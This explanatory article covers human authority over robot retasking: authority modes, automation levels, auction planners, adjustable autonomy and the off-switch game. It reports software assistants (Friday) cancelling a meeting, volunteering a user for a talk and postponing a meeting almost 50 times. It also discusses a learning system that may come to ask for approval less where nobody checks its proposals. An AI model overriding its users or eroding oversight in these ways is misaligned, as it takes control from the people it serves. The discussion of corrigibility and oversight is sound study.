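# Human authority over robot retasking while tasks are in progress

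## What it means to retask a robot, and who can order it

Retasking a robot means switching it to a different task from the one it has begun or is committed to. Robots may need retasking wherever several of them share a job and conditions change while they work, whether they are drones over a forest, taxis in a city or carts on a factory floor. Software can work out a new division of labour, but it is a separate question whether the software may also put it into effect or a person has to agree first. Engineers have argued over versions of that question since at least the 1970s.

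Suppose six drones are searching a forest for two missing hikers. Each drone searches its own sector, and one operator watches all six from a truck at the trailhead. A thermal camera picks up a heat signal outside the searched area, on the far side of a ridge. It could be a person, a deer, or a rock still warm from the afternoon. The planner (the software that works out which robot should do which task) calculates that drone 4 could get there soonest and produces a new assignment that would send it to look, leaving half its sector unsearched. A person or the software now has to decide whether drone 4 goes.

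### Assignment, steering and stopping

Assigning work to an idle robot is easier than retasking a busy one because it doesn't disrupt another task. *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026) describes a scheduler for victim searches that assigns search cells only to idle drones. It starts a new round of scheduling once at least one new observation has come in and a set number of drones are idle, and it sends out only drones with a minimum reserve of energy. Under that rule, no drone would investigate the heat signal beyond the ridge until one came free. The wait is short when tasks are small, as they are in this system, where a drone flies to the centre of a cell, hovers and looks. Waiting for a drone with half a sector left to cover would take longer.

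An operator can also change what a robot is doing without changing its task. *MOSAIC* (2026), a control framework for mixed teams of robots, distinguishes three levels of control. At mission level, the robots pick and claim objectives while the operator sets priorities, and anything the operator does affects the whole team. Task level concerns how one robot carries out the actions its task calls for. At driver level, the operator commands the hardware directly, and the robot pursues no objective on its own. Telling drone 4 to fly lower over its sector is steering, whereas sending it over the ridge is retasking. The distinction can blur, because an operator who takes manual control of drone 4 and flies it across the ridge for a quick look also leaves the sector unsearched, even if the interface doesn't label this as retasking.

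An emergency stop ends a task without replacing it. The person who presses the button only has to judge that the robot's current motion is dangerous. Retasking requires comparing two tasks, so somebody has to know or guess what each is worth.

### From trigger to changeover

The decision about drone 4 has four steps. The *trigger* is whatever reopens the question of which robot does what, here the heat signal. The *proposal* is a specific alternative, here sending drone 4 to that spot now. *Authorisation* makes the proposal binding. The *changeover* is the switch itself, which involves breaking off the search pattern, recording how far drone 4 got, flying it across the ridge and perhaps passing the rest of its sector to drones 3 and 5.

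That handover to the neighbours is easy to forget. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes robots as coordinated when they exchange information to plan interdependent work, so that one robot's decision affects the choices open to the others. An operator who approves one move for drone 4 may also be approving smaller changes for half the fleet.

People can intervene at any of these steps. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), about the closest published parallel to the hiker search, a single operator supervises a fleet of search-and-rescue drones and has to approve each suspected target. The operator therefore has a say over the trigger before reassignment is considered. The operator can also assign a particular drone to a sub-area by hand, or influence the search less directly by changing the assumed probability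 that a sub-area holds more targets.

*HECTOR* (2026), a system for supervising robot fleets, lets the operator initiate retasking during a mission by releasing new work, cancelling a task, raising a task's priority or transferring a robot. One such request took robot 21 off its own task to help another team finish parts of theirs. Two of the operator's requests conflicted 140 seconds into the run. One raised a task's priority, and the other called for ten robots of a certain type to work on a different task. The operator had to choose and kept the priority change. Human orders may therefore need checking against each other before robots act on them.

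At the opposite end, *UAVGENT* (2026) has a language model supervise the drones in a simulated forest search, while an officer issues high-level instructions. When any drone detects the missing person, the language model switches the mission from searching to assisting and sends every drone to encircle the spot. That is reasonable in a search for one person, because nobody is left to find after a correct detection. In a search for two hikers who may have separated, the same rule would pull the drones out of all six sectors after a single detection, which might be a deer.

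### Who holds the authority

Most of these arrangements are forms of *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals and intervenes while machines carry out the work. It is used mainly because direct control takes so many people. *GURU* (2026), which covers the supervision of multi-aircraft teams among other applications, cites a baseline from DARPA, the US military's research agency, of at least one operator for every military uncrewed aircraft. DARPA's CODE programme showed an alternative, with one mission commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, and its OFFSET programme considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots, too many for each to have its own operator. The design aim in *GURU* is to move the person from continuous piloting to setting intent and constraints, handling exceptions and authorising actions. The mode of authority determines how much the person still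 has to authorise.

With *operator-only* authority, the planner may advise, but the operator decides and gives the order. In *approval mode*, the planner proposes a reassignment and nothing changes until the operator accepts it. In *veto mode*, the reassignment goes ahead unless the operator stops it within a set time. In *exception mode*, the machine acts and reports, and the operator steps in only when something looks wrong. Under *full machine authority*, the machine decides and acts without having to consult the operator or report back. The modes are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing.

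| Who holds authority | Drone 4, if the operator does nothing | Level on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only | Stays on its sector | 1 to 4 |
| Approval mode | Stays on its sector while the proposal waits | 5 |
| Veto mode | Leaves when the time runs out | 6 |
| Exception mode | Leaves at once, and the operator gets a report | 7 |
| Full machine authority | Leaves at once, perhaps without the operator hearing of it | 8 to 10 |

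*Standing permission*, which has no row of its own, is authority that a person gives in advance for a defined class of reassignments, so that the planner need not request each one. The operator might tell the planner before take-off that it may divert one drone at a time to any heat signal within a kilometre, but must ask about anything further out. The planner then works much as in exception mode inside that limit, and as in approval mode outside it. Standing permission of some kind is hard to avoid where radio links fail, because an aircraft that cannot reach its commander cannot wait for an answer. *GURU* notes that the CODE trials included flights with communications offline. Drone 4 may also lose contact once the ridge is between it and the truck.

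The names of these modes vary between studies. Human-factors researchers often call approval mode "management by consent". They use "management by exception" sometimes for exception mode and sometimes for veto mode. The difference matters because an operator in veto mode can stop drone 4 before it leaves, while an operator in exception mode can only call it back.

### Ten levels and four stages

The ten-level scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of the remote control of undersea vehicles. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), fully autonomous machines were not available to them, so they proposed intermediate levels to get some of the benefit. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5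 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and then informs the person always, on request, or only if its own rules call for it, respectively. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person altogether. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, interprets the scale as mainly about authority, meaning who makes the final decision, and much less about how person and computer work together.

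The short list that most people cite leaves out much of the original, which ran to three pages. Johnson and colleagues point out that Sheridan and Verplank listed separate functions for requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. The original therefore separates proposal, authorisation and changeover. Level 6 has also changed, from the computer informing the person "in plenty of time to stop it" to allowing only "a restricted time to veto". An operator with five other drones to watch might not be able to use the veto in a restricted time.

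Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) then changed what the scale applies to. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* they divided a task into four stages, namely acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and allowed each stage its own degree of automation. In the hiker search the cameras can gather heat images with no human help. Software might flag the signal but leave the operator to judge whether it looks like a person. The planner might choose the drone and then have to wait for consent, while the flight over the ridge is fully automatic. No single number describes that system. (The stages do not line up exactly with the four steps of retasking. A trigger takes in both acquiring and analysing information, while proposal and authorisation both belong to deciding.)

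The effect of automation seems to depend on which stage the machine takes over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which operators had less work and a better grasp of the situation when the machine selected among the options, though performance improved only slightly. Performance got worse when person and machine generated the options together.

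Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form a ladder. If the person has no other way to learn what the options are, whoever filters them holds much of the power, even though offering options looks like a humbler function than choosing one. For example, the planner might offer drones 2 and 4 for the heat signal and leave out drone 6 because of a rule about battery reserves. The operator formally makes the final choice but never learns that drone 6 was nearer. Johnson and colleagues also note that Sheridan and Verplank wrote their table for "a single elemental decisive step", and that in it only the person can request options. In retasking, the planner often starts the exchange, at a moment the operator did not choose, and one approval can set off several further changes.

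In a reply to fellow researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this family may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match what people observe in practice. It is therefore safer to use the levels and stages as a vocabulary than to rely on them to predict how operators will behave.

### In the loop and on the loop

Policy documents and the press often use two looser phrases. A person is *in the loop* when a decision requires their action, as in operator-only authority and approval mode. A person is *on the loop* when the machine proceeds by default while the person watches and can intervene, as in veto and exception modes. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, objects that whether to stay in the loop is not a yes-or-no choice but a question of which level of automation to use. That objection is fair, and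 the phrases also obscure the fact that a person's role can differ by stage. For example, an operator can be in the loop for confirming a target and on the loop for sending the drone.

In the automation scale that EU Drone Port publishes, a person supervising an automated function watches its outcomes without seeing the machine's internal states. The designers have to supply whatever that person needs to move from "on-the-loop" to "in-the-loop". At the next level up, "Manage by Exception", the person no longer has to monitor the function, and the machine alerts them only when an issue arises. The person and the machine may also each leave an operation to the other. To address this, *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a requirement that a system should indicate whether a human or the machine is expected to perform a given operation at a given time.

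### Speed on one side, knowledge on the other

One reason to consult a person is that the planner can be wrong. Cummings grants that such software is fast and handles complex computation far better than people do, but calls it "notoriously brittle" because it can consider only the quantifiable variables that its designers identified as critical. She gives weather and enemy movement as examples of things that no one can fully list beforehand. She adds that the meaning of "optimal" keeps changing in such settings, and that under time pressure a good-enough answer now is often better than a refined one later.

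People can supply some of what the planner lacks, though not reliably. Cummings notes that it is very difficult to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and a search for missing hikers can last days. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator to do the rest. The operator must then monitor the system, which is tiring, and occasionally make difficult interventions that ordinary work provides no practice for.

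Suppose a ranger radioed the truck ten minutes ago about a forestry crew camping beyond the ridge. The planner has no variable for a radio call, so it still proposes drone 4. The operator could reject the proposal in a second, but she may be studying a suspected target on drone 2's video and not get to it for three minutes. In veto mode, drone 4 will have left by then. Or she may look at the proposal immediately, assume the software has already accounted for the camp, and accept.

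## How a fleet works out a new assignment, and what switching costs

Before the operator sees a proposal to divert drone 4, the planner has reopened the plan, compared the drones that could go and ruled out all the others. A mistake in the figures it used is hard for the operator to spot, because the screen usually shows the chosen drone without the calculations.

### What sets off a replan

Some planners replan at regular intervals, while others, such as *HECTOR*, replan in response to events. *HECTOR* does so when the teams have finished more than half the tasks in the current plan, when a mission arrives or changes, or when a team reports that it can no longer do its part, for instance after a robot fails.

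The four kinds of operator request all count as changes to the mission, but they affect the calculation differently. A new mission goes on the list of work to assign. A cancellation deletes a mission and the candidate plans that relied on it. A new deadline or priority changes the weights in the planner's score, so the search favours urgent work. An order to move particular robots is a constraint that the planner has to build its teams around.

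Replanning less often reduces computing time but leaves robots working to an old plan for longer. In *HECTOR*, when the planner waited for six finished tasks instead of two before replanning, total replanning time fell from 9.3 to 3.5 seconds, but the time from the release of work to its completion rose by about 40%.

### Scoring the candidates

Suppose two drones, A and B, are both busy when a new task appears. Drone A is closer and has the better camera, so the new task is worth more if A does it. But A's current task is also worth more than B's.

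| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the new task | 70 | 55 |
| Value of the current task | 40 | 20 |
| Switching cost | 15 | 10 |
| Net gain from moving | 15 | 25 |

The net gain is the value of the new task, minus the value of the task the drone gives up, minus the switching cost. Moving A gains 15 and moving B gains 25, so B should go. A planner that looked only at the new task would send A, and the fleet would end up with 75 units of value instead of 85. (Leaving both drones alone would give 60.)

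The sum assumes that no other drone picks up the abandoned task. If a third drone could finish A's current task at an extra cost of 12, moving A would gain 70 − 15 − 12, or 43, and A would be the better choice. Scoring the drones one at a time misses this, which is a reason to score whole plans.

*HECTOR* scores whole plans, and lower scores are better. It adds up the time at which the last team will finish, the total cost of the teams' work, and how far each mission still is from completion, weighted by the operator's priorities. Such scores are less objective than they look because somebody chose the weights.

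### Bidding for tasks

A single planner for the whole fleet can settle conflicts as it computes the plan. *HECTOR*, for example, rules out any plan that puts a robot in two teams. Robots that plan for themselves need another way to avoid all flying to the same place. One widely used method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) presented as a form of auction in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. A bundle is the set of tasks that one robot plans to do.

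The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, each robot adds to its bundle the tasks that most improve its plan and bids on each. The bid is the marginal gain, meaning the score of the robot's plan with the task minus the score without it. In the second phase, neighbouring robots exchange bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. A robot that loses a task must also re-evaluate the tasks planned after it, because it calculated those bids assuming it would start from the lost task. The two phases repeat until the assignments stop changing.

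In the example, A bids 15 for the new task and B bids 25. They exchange bids and B takes the task. B wins because each drone measures its gain against the task it already has. If both drones cleared their plans and bid from scratch, the new task would be worth 55 to A after its switching cost and 45 to B. A would win, and the fleet would get the worse result of 75. The designer therefore has to specify what "marginal gain" is measured from.

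In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues used CBBA in their OPS-USERS planning system, where it planned for four vehicles and ten tasks in under a second. They point out that a vehicle needs to know only what the others bid, not where they are or where they are heading. This reduces communication, but drone A would still bid 15 even if the third drone could take over its old task, because A works out its bid from its own state alone.

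CBBA guarantees a conflict-free assignment only if messages can get from any robot to any other, directly or through relays. If the ridge in the hiker search cut A off from B, each would have the highest bid it knew of, and both might go. Message delays cause milder trouble. In *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, Johnson, Ponda and colleagues started from a version of CBBA that doesn't require robots to exchange messages in step, and extended it to handle the problems of running in real time.

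A test in *HECTOR* suggests that even short message delays can affect this sort of bargaining. Within a team chasing moving targets, each robot can propose to switch targets if the switch would help the worse-off of the two groups involved. The developers delayed the robots' messages by 0.01 to 0.1 seconds. The team still caught its targets, but the robots divided them up differently, and the job took 41.2 seconds instead of 31.0. *HECTOR* calls this increase slight, though it is about a third. The figures seem to come from a single pair of runs, so the size of the effect may not mean much.

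An operator can influence an auction without taking it over. In OPS-USERS, the operator decides which tasks go into the plan, and the vehicles divide them among themselves. Guillet (2025), in *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative*, describes a more direct method, in which a person overrides or adjusts the bids and the robots plan around the change. An operator who knew about the forestry crew camped beyond the ridge could lower every drone's bid for the heat signal. Guillet reports that the fleets adapted better across 880 experiments (88 configurations on ten task schedules), but the paper is a short summary and doesn't give the size of the improvement.

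### How small errors turn into churning

The planner chose B over A by a margin of 10, which is small given that all six numbers in the table are estimates. Suppose that on the next cycle a new camera reading raises the task's value for A from 70 to 76, and a gust of wind lowers its value for B from 55 to 50. Both changes are under 10%. If the planner scores the drones as though neither had moved, A now gains 21 and B gains 20, so it recalls B and sends A. One cycle later the readings drift back, and it recalls A and sends B again.

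Each reversal carries a switching penalty of 25, assuming that the penalty is the same for going back as for going out. If the original values were right all along, sending B and leaving it there gives the fleet 85. One reversal reduces that to 55, which is worse than the 60 from ignoring the new task. A second reversal reduces it to 35, even though the right drone is back on the job. This is churning, and each decision in it looked like an improvement at the time.

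Planning further ahead doesn't necessarily help. *HECTOR* plans only a few tasks at a time, partly because new missions keep overturning long plans, which may make assignments switch back and forth. But very short plans break the work into fragments and force the planner to run more often.

People can cause churning too. In the main *HECTOR* simulation, the planner formed a team for task 6 at 15 seconds, and the operator cancelled the task at 24 seconds. The operator may have been right to cancel, but any distance the robots had travelled by then was wasted.

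### Keeping a plan steady

The most basic remedy is to count switching costs from where the robots are now. With B already on the new task, replacing it with A adds switching costs of 15 to move A and 10 to send B back. On the second set of readings, keeping B on the new task is worth 90 and the swap is worth 71, so B stays. The new task would have to be worth over 45 more to A than to B before a swap was the better choice. *HECTOR* does part of this by working out when and where each robot will next be free, and planning from there.

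That only works if the switching costs are accurate, and they are often the least certain figures in the calculation. Travel is easy to estimate, but it is hard to put a value on a half-finished search pattern, or on the disruption to a neighbouring robot that has to finish it. Designers therefore add cruder protections.

One is a *minimum-gain threshold*, which lets the planner change an assignment only if the new one is better by a set amount, say 10. A's lead of 1 on the second cycle would not have been enough. The threshold also blocks real improvements of less than 10, and a fleet can lose a lot by missing many of them.

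*Filtering* smooths the estimates before the planner compares them. Suppose four successive readings put the difference between the task's value to A and its value to B at 15, 26, 14 and 27. A planner that scores the drones as though neither had moved picks A whenever the difference is above 25, so it changes its choice three times. The running average of the same readings never goes above 21, so B keeps the task. However, filtering also delays the response to real changes. If the difference held steady at 15 for four readings and then jumped to 30, a plain running average would need nine more readings to pass 25. Giving recent readings more weight shortens the delay but removes less of the noise.

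A *commitment period* fixes an assignment for a set time or until the task is done. *HECTOR* applies this strictly, so replanning can move tasks that no team has started but does not interrupt tasks under way. When the operator brought forward the deadline for task 8, the team working on task 7 continued, and the planner formed a new team for task 8. The operator can still transfer individual robots, as with robot 21, although according to the paper's timeline that robot's first task had already finished. Robots may trade targets freely within a task.

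Researchers describe this as a choice between commitment and opportunism. Commitment makes sense when estimates are noisy and switching is very disruptive. It is a poor rule for the hiker search, where a rare discovery can be worth more than everything else the drones are doing. *HECTOR* does not measure what its rule saves, because it applies the same replanning conditions to all the methods it compares.

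*Plan repair* changes only the part of the plan that new information affects. When a *HECTOR* team exploring an area finds a new job, the planner gives it to the robot that can fit it in with the least extra work, and that robot then resumes exploring. Vehicles in OPS-USERS can swap tasks among themselves, which Cummings and colleagues say is faster than waiting for a person or a central planner to decide. Repairs leave most of the fleet undisturbed, but after enough of them the plan may be much worse than one made from scratch.

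### Commands that arrive too soon

A good order can also do harm if it comes at the wrong time. In a swarm, a large group of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours, a command takes time to spread. If a second command arrives before the robots have settled, it can leave them more scattered than if the operator had waited. Researchers call the benefit of leaving the swarm alone *neglect benevolence*. This differs from neglect tolerance, a more familiar idea in robot supervision, which is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance suffers.

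In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre square to look for 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was at a disadvantage. Each time a person sent a new heading, every robot misread it by a new random amount, then corrected itself every two seconds by averaging its heading with its neighbours'.

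Each participant worked under three conditions. The first had no delay. In the second, messages took 10 seconds each way, so people waited 20 seconds to see the effect of an order. The third had the same delay plus a display predicting where the robots would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Swarm connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
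| Average targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

With a delay, people gave fewer commands and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence, but it supports only half of the idea. Leaving the swarm alone did seem to help it settle, but it found fewer targets when people had no predictive display. With the display, the number of targets found was not significantly different from the no-delay condition, though 21 participants are too few to show that the two were equal. The delay also deprived operators of current information, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of waiting from the harm of not seeing. Making people wait while showing them the swarm live would have been a cleaner test.

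The theory is better established. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) defined the effect formally, proved that it exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to issue a command. They argue that people have limited ability to judge that moment and could use automated help. In a follow-up experiment, *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that displays showing how much the robots agree can improve performance.

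The drones in the hiker search don't average their headings, so the swarm results apply only loosely to them. A small fleet using CBBA can agree on an assignment in about a second, and an operator is unlikely to interrupt that. The physical changeover takes much longer. If drones 3 and 5 are still taking over the rest of drone 4's sector when another order arrives, they may leave unsearched areas that are on no drone's task list.

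### How quickly the machine finishes its part

In a simulation with 80 robots, *HECTOR* replanned 12 times in just over three minutes. Each replan took 0.36 seconds on average and 0.87 seconds at most. With 170 robots and 100 tasks, the slowest replan took 1.65 seconds. These simulations ran on a single laptop and did not include the radio delays of a real fleet.

*HECTOR* is fast because it plans only six tasks ahead and groups robots into teams first. In a comparison with 80 robots and 30 tasks, a version that assigned every known task at once averaged 53 seconds per plan and once took almost seven minutes. A conventional optimisation over all the robots and tasks averaged 90 seconds. A person could easily answer a yes-or-no question in that time, so whether the machine has to wait for the human depends on which planner the designers chose.

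*HECTOR* does not report how long the operator took to make any decision, including the choice between two conflicting requests. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to read and accept a proposal, which is quick for someone also watching other robots. That is about 28 times as long as the average replan, and approving all 12 replans would have taken two of the run's three minutes.

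## When waiting for a person is worth the delay

Asking for approval takes time even when the operator agrees with the planner. Drone 4 can keep searching its sector in the meantime, but a hiker beyond the ridge may wander off or get colder, and the search pattern may take the drone further from the hiker. The delay makes sense only if the operator is likely to make a better decision than the planner would, and soon enough for it to matter.

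### Handing a decision over and leaving it there

The best-known model of this trade-off came from office software. In 2000, about ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants, each called Friday, to manage their meetings. A Friday could tell colleagues that its user would be late, postpone a meeting or cancel it. It often lacked the information to determine what its user intended, but constant questions would have been a nuisance.

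*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes problems with the first version of Friday, a software assistant that learned from users' past answers when to decide for itself and when to ask. It waited indefinitely for an answer while everyone else sat in the meeting room, so the developers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a talk he didn't want to give. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its learned rule did not account for the annoyance to everyone else.

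The unlimited wait was set without considering the harm from delay, and the five-minute limit without considering how bad Friday's own decision might be.

### Comparing plans for who decides

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with a calculation that compares whole plans for who decides and when. It uses four quantities:

- the expected quality of each party's decision, which covers both how likely that party is to be right and how much a mistake would cost
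- the probability that each party will have answered by a given time
- the cost of leaving the decision unmade until then
- the price and effect of rearranging commitments to teammates to allow more time.

One possible plan, which Scerri and colleagues write as H(5)A, is to ask the human, wait up to five minutes, and then let the machine decide if no answer has arrived. The plan's expected value is the sum of two parts. The first covers answers that arrive in time. For each moment before the limit, the machine subtracts the loss from waiting that long from the quality of the human's decision, then multiplies the result by the chance that the answer arrives at that moment. It adds up these products. The second part is the quality of the machine's own decision minus the loss from the whole wait, multiplied by the chance that no answer arrives in time. The machine also calculates the expected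 value of other plans, including acting at once and waiting indefinitely, and follows the plan with the highest value.

Buying time means changing what teammates expect, so that a late decision does less harm. Friday did this by postponing the meeting. Drone 4 could hold position near the ridge while the planner tells drones 3 and 5 that their neighbour will finish late. The model then calculates the harm from waiting as if the delay were shorter by a certain amount, and subtracts a fixed penalty for making the change. Scerri and colleagues found that buying time helps most when a prompt answer is neither very likely nor very unlikely. The extra time is unnecessary if the operator is about to answer, and it doesn't help if the operator has left the truck.

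The table gives the values that the model assigned to four plans for two kinds of meeting.

| Plan | Small meeting, user in office | Large meeting, user away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −277 | about −2 × 10^17 |
| Ask, wait, then act | 41.9 | 14.6 |
| Ask, buy time, then act | 42.05 | 7.7 |

The figure for waiting indefinitely is absurd because it assumes that the harm from delay grows exponentially, so it shouldn't be taken literally. The other rows show that asking helps a great deal when the user is at a desk and answers in about five minutes, but not when the user is away and takes about an hour. In that case, postponing a large meeting makes matters worse.

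### How well it worked

The rebuilt Fridays ran around the clock from June to December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, they made at least half of the postponements without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier disasters recurred and that the remaining mistakes were usually minor, such as handing over a decision a few minutes too early. Some users started arriving early for meetings in case their Friday classed them as late and postponed the meeting. The study compared results before and after the rebuild, and the developers were among the users, so it is better evidence that the old rules were bad than that the new plans were the best available.

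In 70% of randomly generated problems with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best plan transferred control more than once. When the harm from delay grew slowly, the best plan usually gave the decision to the most capable party and left it there. When the harm grew quickly, the best plan usually gave that party a brief chance to answer and then let the machine act. A fixed plan can still be good enough if the decisions are all alike. When the task was choosing who would present at research meetings, three lines of code closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the full calculation.

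When the developers varied the penalty for postponing a meeting, the software asked its user most often at moderate penalties. When the penalty was low, a mistake didn't matter much, and when it was very high, postponing was clearly the wrong choice. If the same holds for a fleet, operators will get the most requests about moves that are moderately disruptive.

### When to stop waiting

A simple rule for when to stop waiting follows from the model. Suppose the planner has asked about drone 4 and has no answer yet. Waiting one more second brings some chance of an answer, which is worth the difference in quality between the operator's decision and the planner's. It also costs one more second of delay. The planner should keep waiting while

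(chance per second of an answer) × (gain from the human's decision) > cost of one more second.

Suppose the operator's decision is worth 20 points more than the planner's, and she takes 20 seconds to answer on average. The chance of an answer in any second is then about 1 in 20, so waiting gains about 1 point a second on average. The planner should wait if delay loses 0.5 points a second, but act without asking if it loses 2.

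Delay often does more harm per second as it goes on. Suppose the penalty per second starts at zero and rises as 0.05*t*, where *t* is the number of seconds since the request. It reaches 1 point a second at 20 seconds, and the planner should stop waiting then. The operator will have answered by that time in 63% of cases. On average, asking with a 20-second limit is 7.4 points better than acting at once. Asking with no limit is on average no better than acting at once, because the penalties from rare long waits cancel the gains from good answers.

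These figures also set a limit on what the planner should give up for more time. If holding drone 4 near the ridge at 20 seconds would reset the delay penalty to zero, the planner could gain another 7.4 points from waiting. Holding is worth it if the lost searching and disruption take away fewer points than that. The same calculation would justify a second hold and a third, which is how a Friday could postpone one meeting almost 50 times. In the rebuilt version, the penalty for postponing rose each time, and a fourth postponement was impossible.

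All this assumes the operator examines the proposal. If she accepts half the requests without looking, those answers are no better than the planner's own choice, and the average gain falls from 20 points to 10. Waiting then gains 0.5 points a second, and the limit drops to 10 seconds. The benefit of asking falls by more than half, from 7.4 points to 2.1.

The rule also assumes a constant chance of an answer, however long the operator has been silent. Scerri and colleagues use this assumption in their worked examples and call it a reasonable approximation for people moving around a building. It is less convincing for someone at a screen, who cannot read and judge a proposal in the first second. The true chance therefore starts near zero, and a planner that looked only one second ahead would stop waiting immediately.

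Silence can also be informative. Suppose the operator is equally likely to be at the screen, where she answers in 10 seconds on average, or away from it, where she doesn't answer at all. The chance of an answer starts at 1 in 20 per second, as before, but falls with each silent second because it becomes more likely that she is away. If each second of delay loses 0.5 points, the planner should give up after 11 seconds. If the chance of an answer had stayed constant, it would have kept waiting.

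The rule also treats each request separately, although requests in a queue delay one another. And it assumes the planner's own decision is equally good no matter when the planner makes it, which would be wrong if the heat signal were moving.

### Shorter deadlines and systems that learn when to ask

*Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) applies the approach, previously used in offices, to teams of many drones and a few people. A small program carries each pending decision around the team and either gets a person's input or makes the decision itself. The aim was to give people responsibility for the important decisions without letting a slow answer disrupt the whole team.

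People have seconds to decide in an emergency, rather than the minutes they have in an office, and they make mistakes when working that fast. The Friday calculation assumed that any answer from the user was correct. In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) object to that assumption, noting that human advice had sometimes made a simulated disaster-response team perform worse. A commander who can see the whole fire may not see what a particular fire engine is facing. Their model therefore adds the option of taking time to settle a disagreement before anyone acts.

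It also treats time as continuous, because a planner that checks the clock at coarse intervals can miss the last useful moment. In one test setting, the human took about 3 seconds to decide and the software about half a second. The best plan left the decision with the human if more than 3.6 seconds remained before the deadline, and otherwise gave it to the software. If the human disputed the software's decision, settling the disagreement took about 9 seconds but varied a lot, and it was worth trying only if at least 14.8 seconds remained.

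Schurr and colleagues then simulated six fire engines responding to fires that would spread out of control in 8.7 seconds. When the software disputed the commander's decision, their method saved more buildings than always accepting the decision or always rejecting it. The advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to settle. However, the commander was also simulated, and the experimenters set the chance that an objection was useful at 50%. The result supports the planning method if someone can supply realistic figures for human commanders.

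A system might learn those figures while it works. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that chooses among four levels of autonomy for each action. Depending on the level, a person does the action, approves it beforehand, watches and can override it, or isn't involved. The robot records approvals, refusals and overrides, uses them to predict how people will respond in similar situations, and picks the level with the lowest expected penalty, including a penalty for using human help. It needs a person's permission before it tries a level that its current limits rule out. Basich and colleagues recommend that those limits start out stricter where failure would be more serious.

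They describe the system's "true competence" as the highest level of autonomy it can handle without human overrides. This definition works if people override when they should. But if an operator accepts proposals out of habit or doesn't notice a bad one, the record looks the same as if the planner were always right. The system would then learn to request approval less often in situations where nobody had been checking its proposals.

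### The off-switch game

The stopping rule takes the gain from the human's decision as given. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains where that gain comes from by examining when a machine built to serve a person has reason to let that person stop it. The machine can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow or stop it. Its goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure how good the action is, while the person knows.

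If the person always chooses correctly, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, because she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose sending drone 4 over the ridge scores 30 points if the heat signal needs checking and −20 if it doesn't, while staying scores 0. The operator has heard the ranger's radio call about the forestry crew and knows whether the signal needs checking. We can model human error as a single probability that she gets it wrong, much as *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) recasts the game with a probability that the human acts rationally.

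| | Planner thinks 50% chance it is worth a look | Planner thinks 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Value of sending drone 4 without asking | 5 | 25 |
| Value of asking an operator who is always right | 15 | 27 |
| Gain from asking | 10 | 2 |
| Operator error rate above which asking doesn't pay | 40% | 7% |

When the planner's confidence is low, asking the operator brings a large gain and can be worthwhile even if the operator is often wrong. Asking brings little gain when confidence is high, so it is worthwhile only if the operator is nearly always right. If the mean response time is 20 seconds and the delay penalty rises as 0.05*t*, the gain of 10 points justifies waiting 10 seconds, and the gain of 2 justifies only 2 seconds.

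Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, in which people are likeliest to choose wrongly when little is at stake. If the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

σ²*r* − |μ|*p*.

Here *r* measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and *p* is the chance that she overrides the machine's best guess. An operator who accepts everything has an *r* of zero. When the diversion is already the planner's best guess, *p* is also zero, and the incentive disappears because asking her would only delay the same action.

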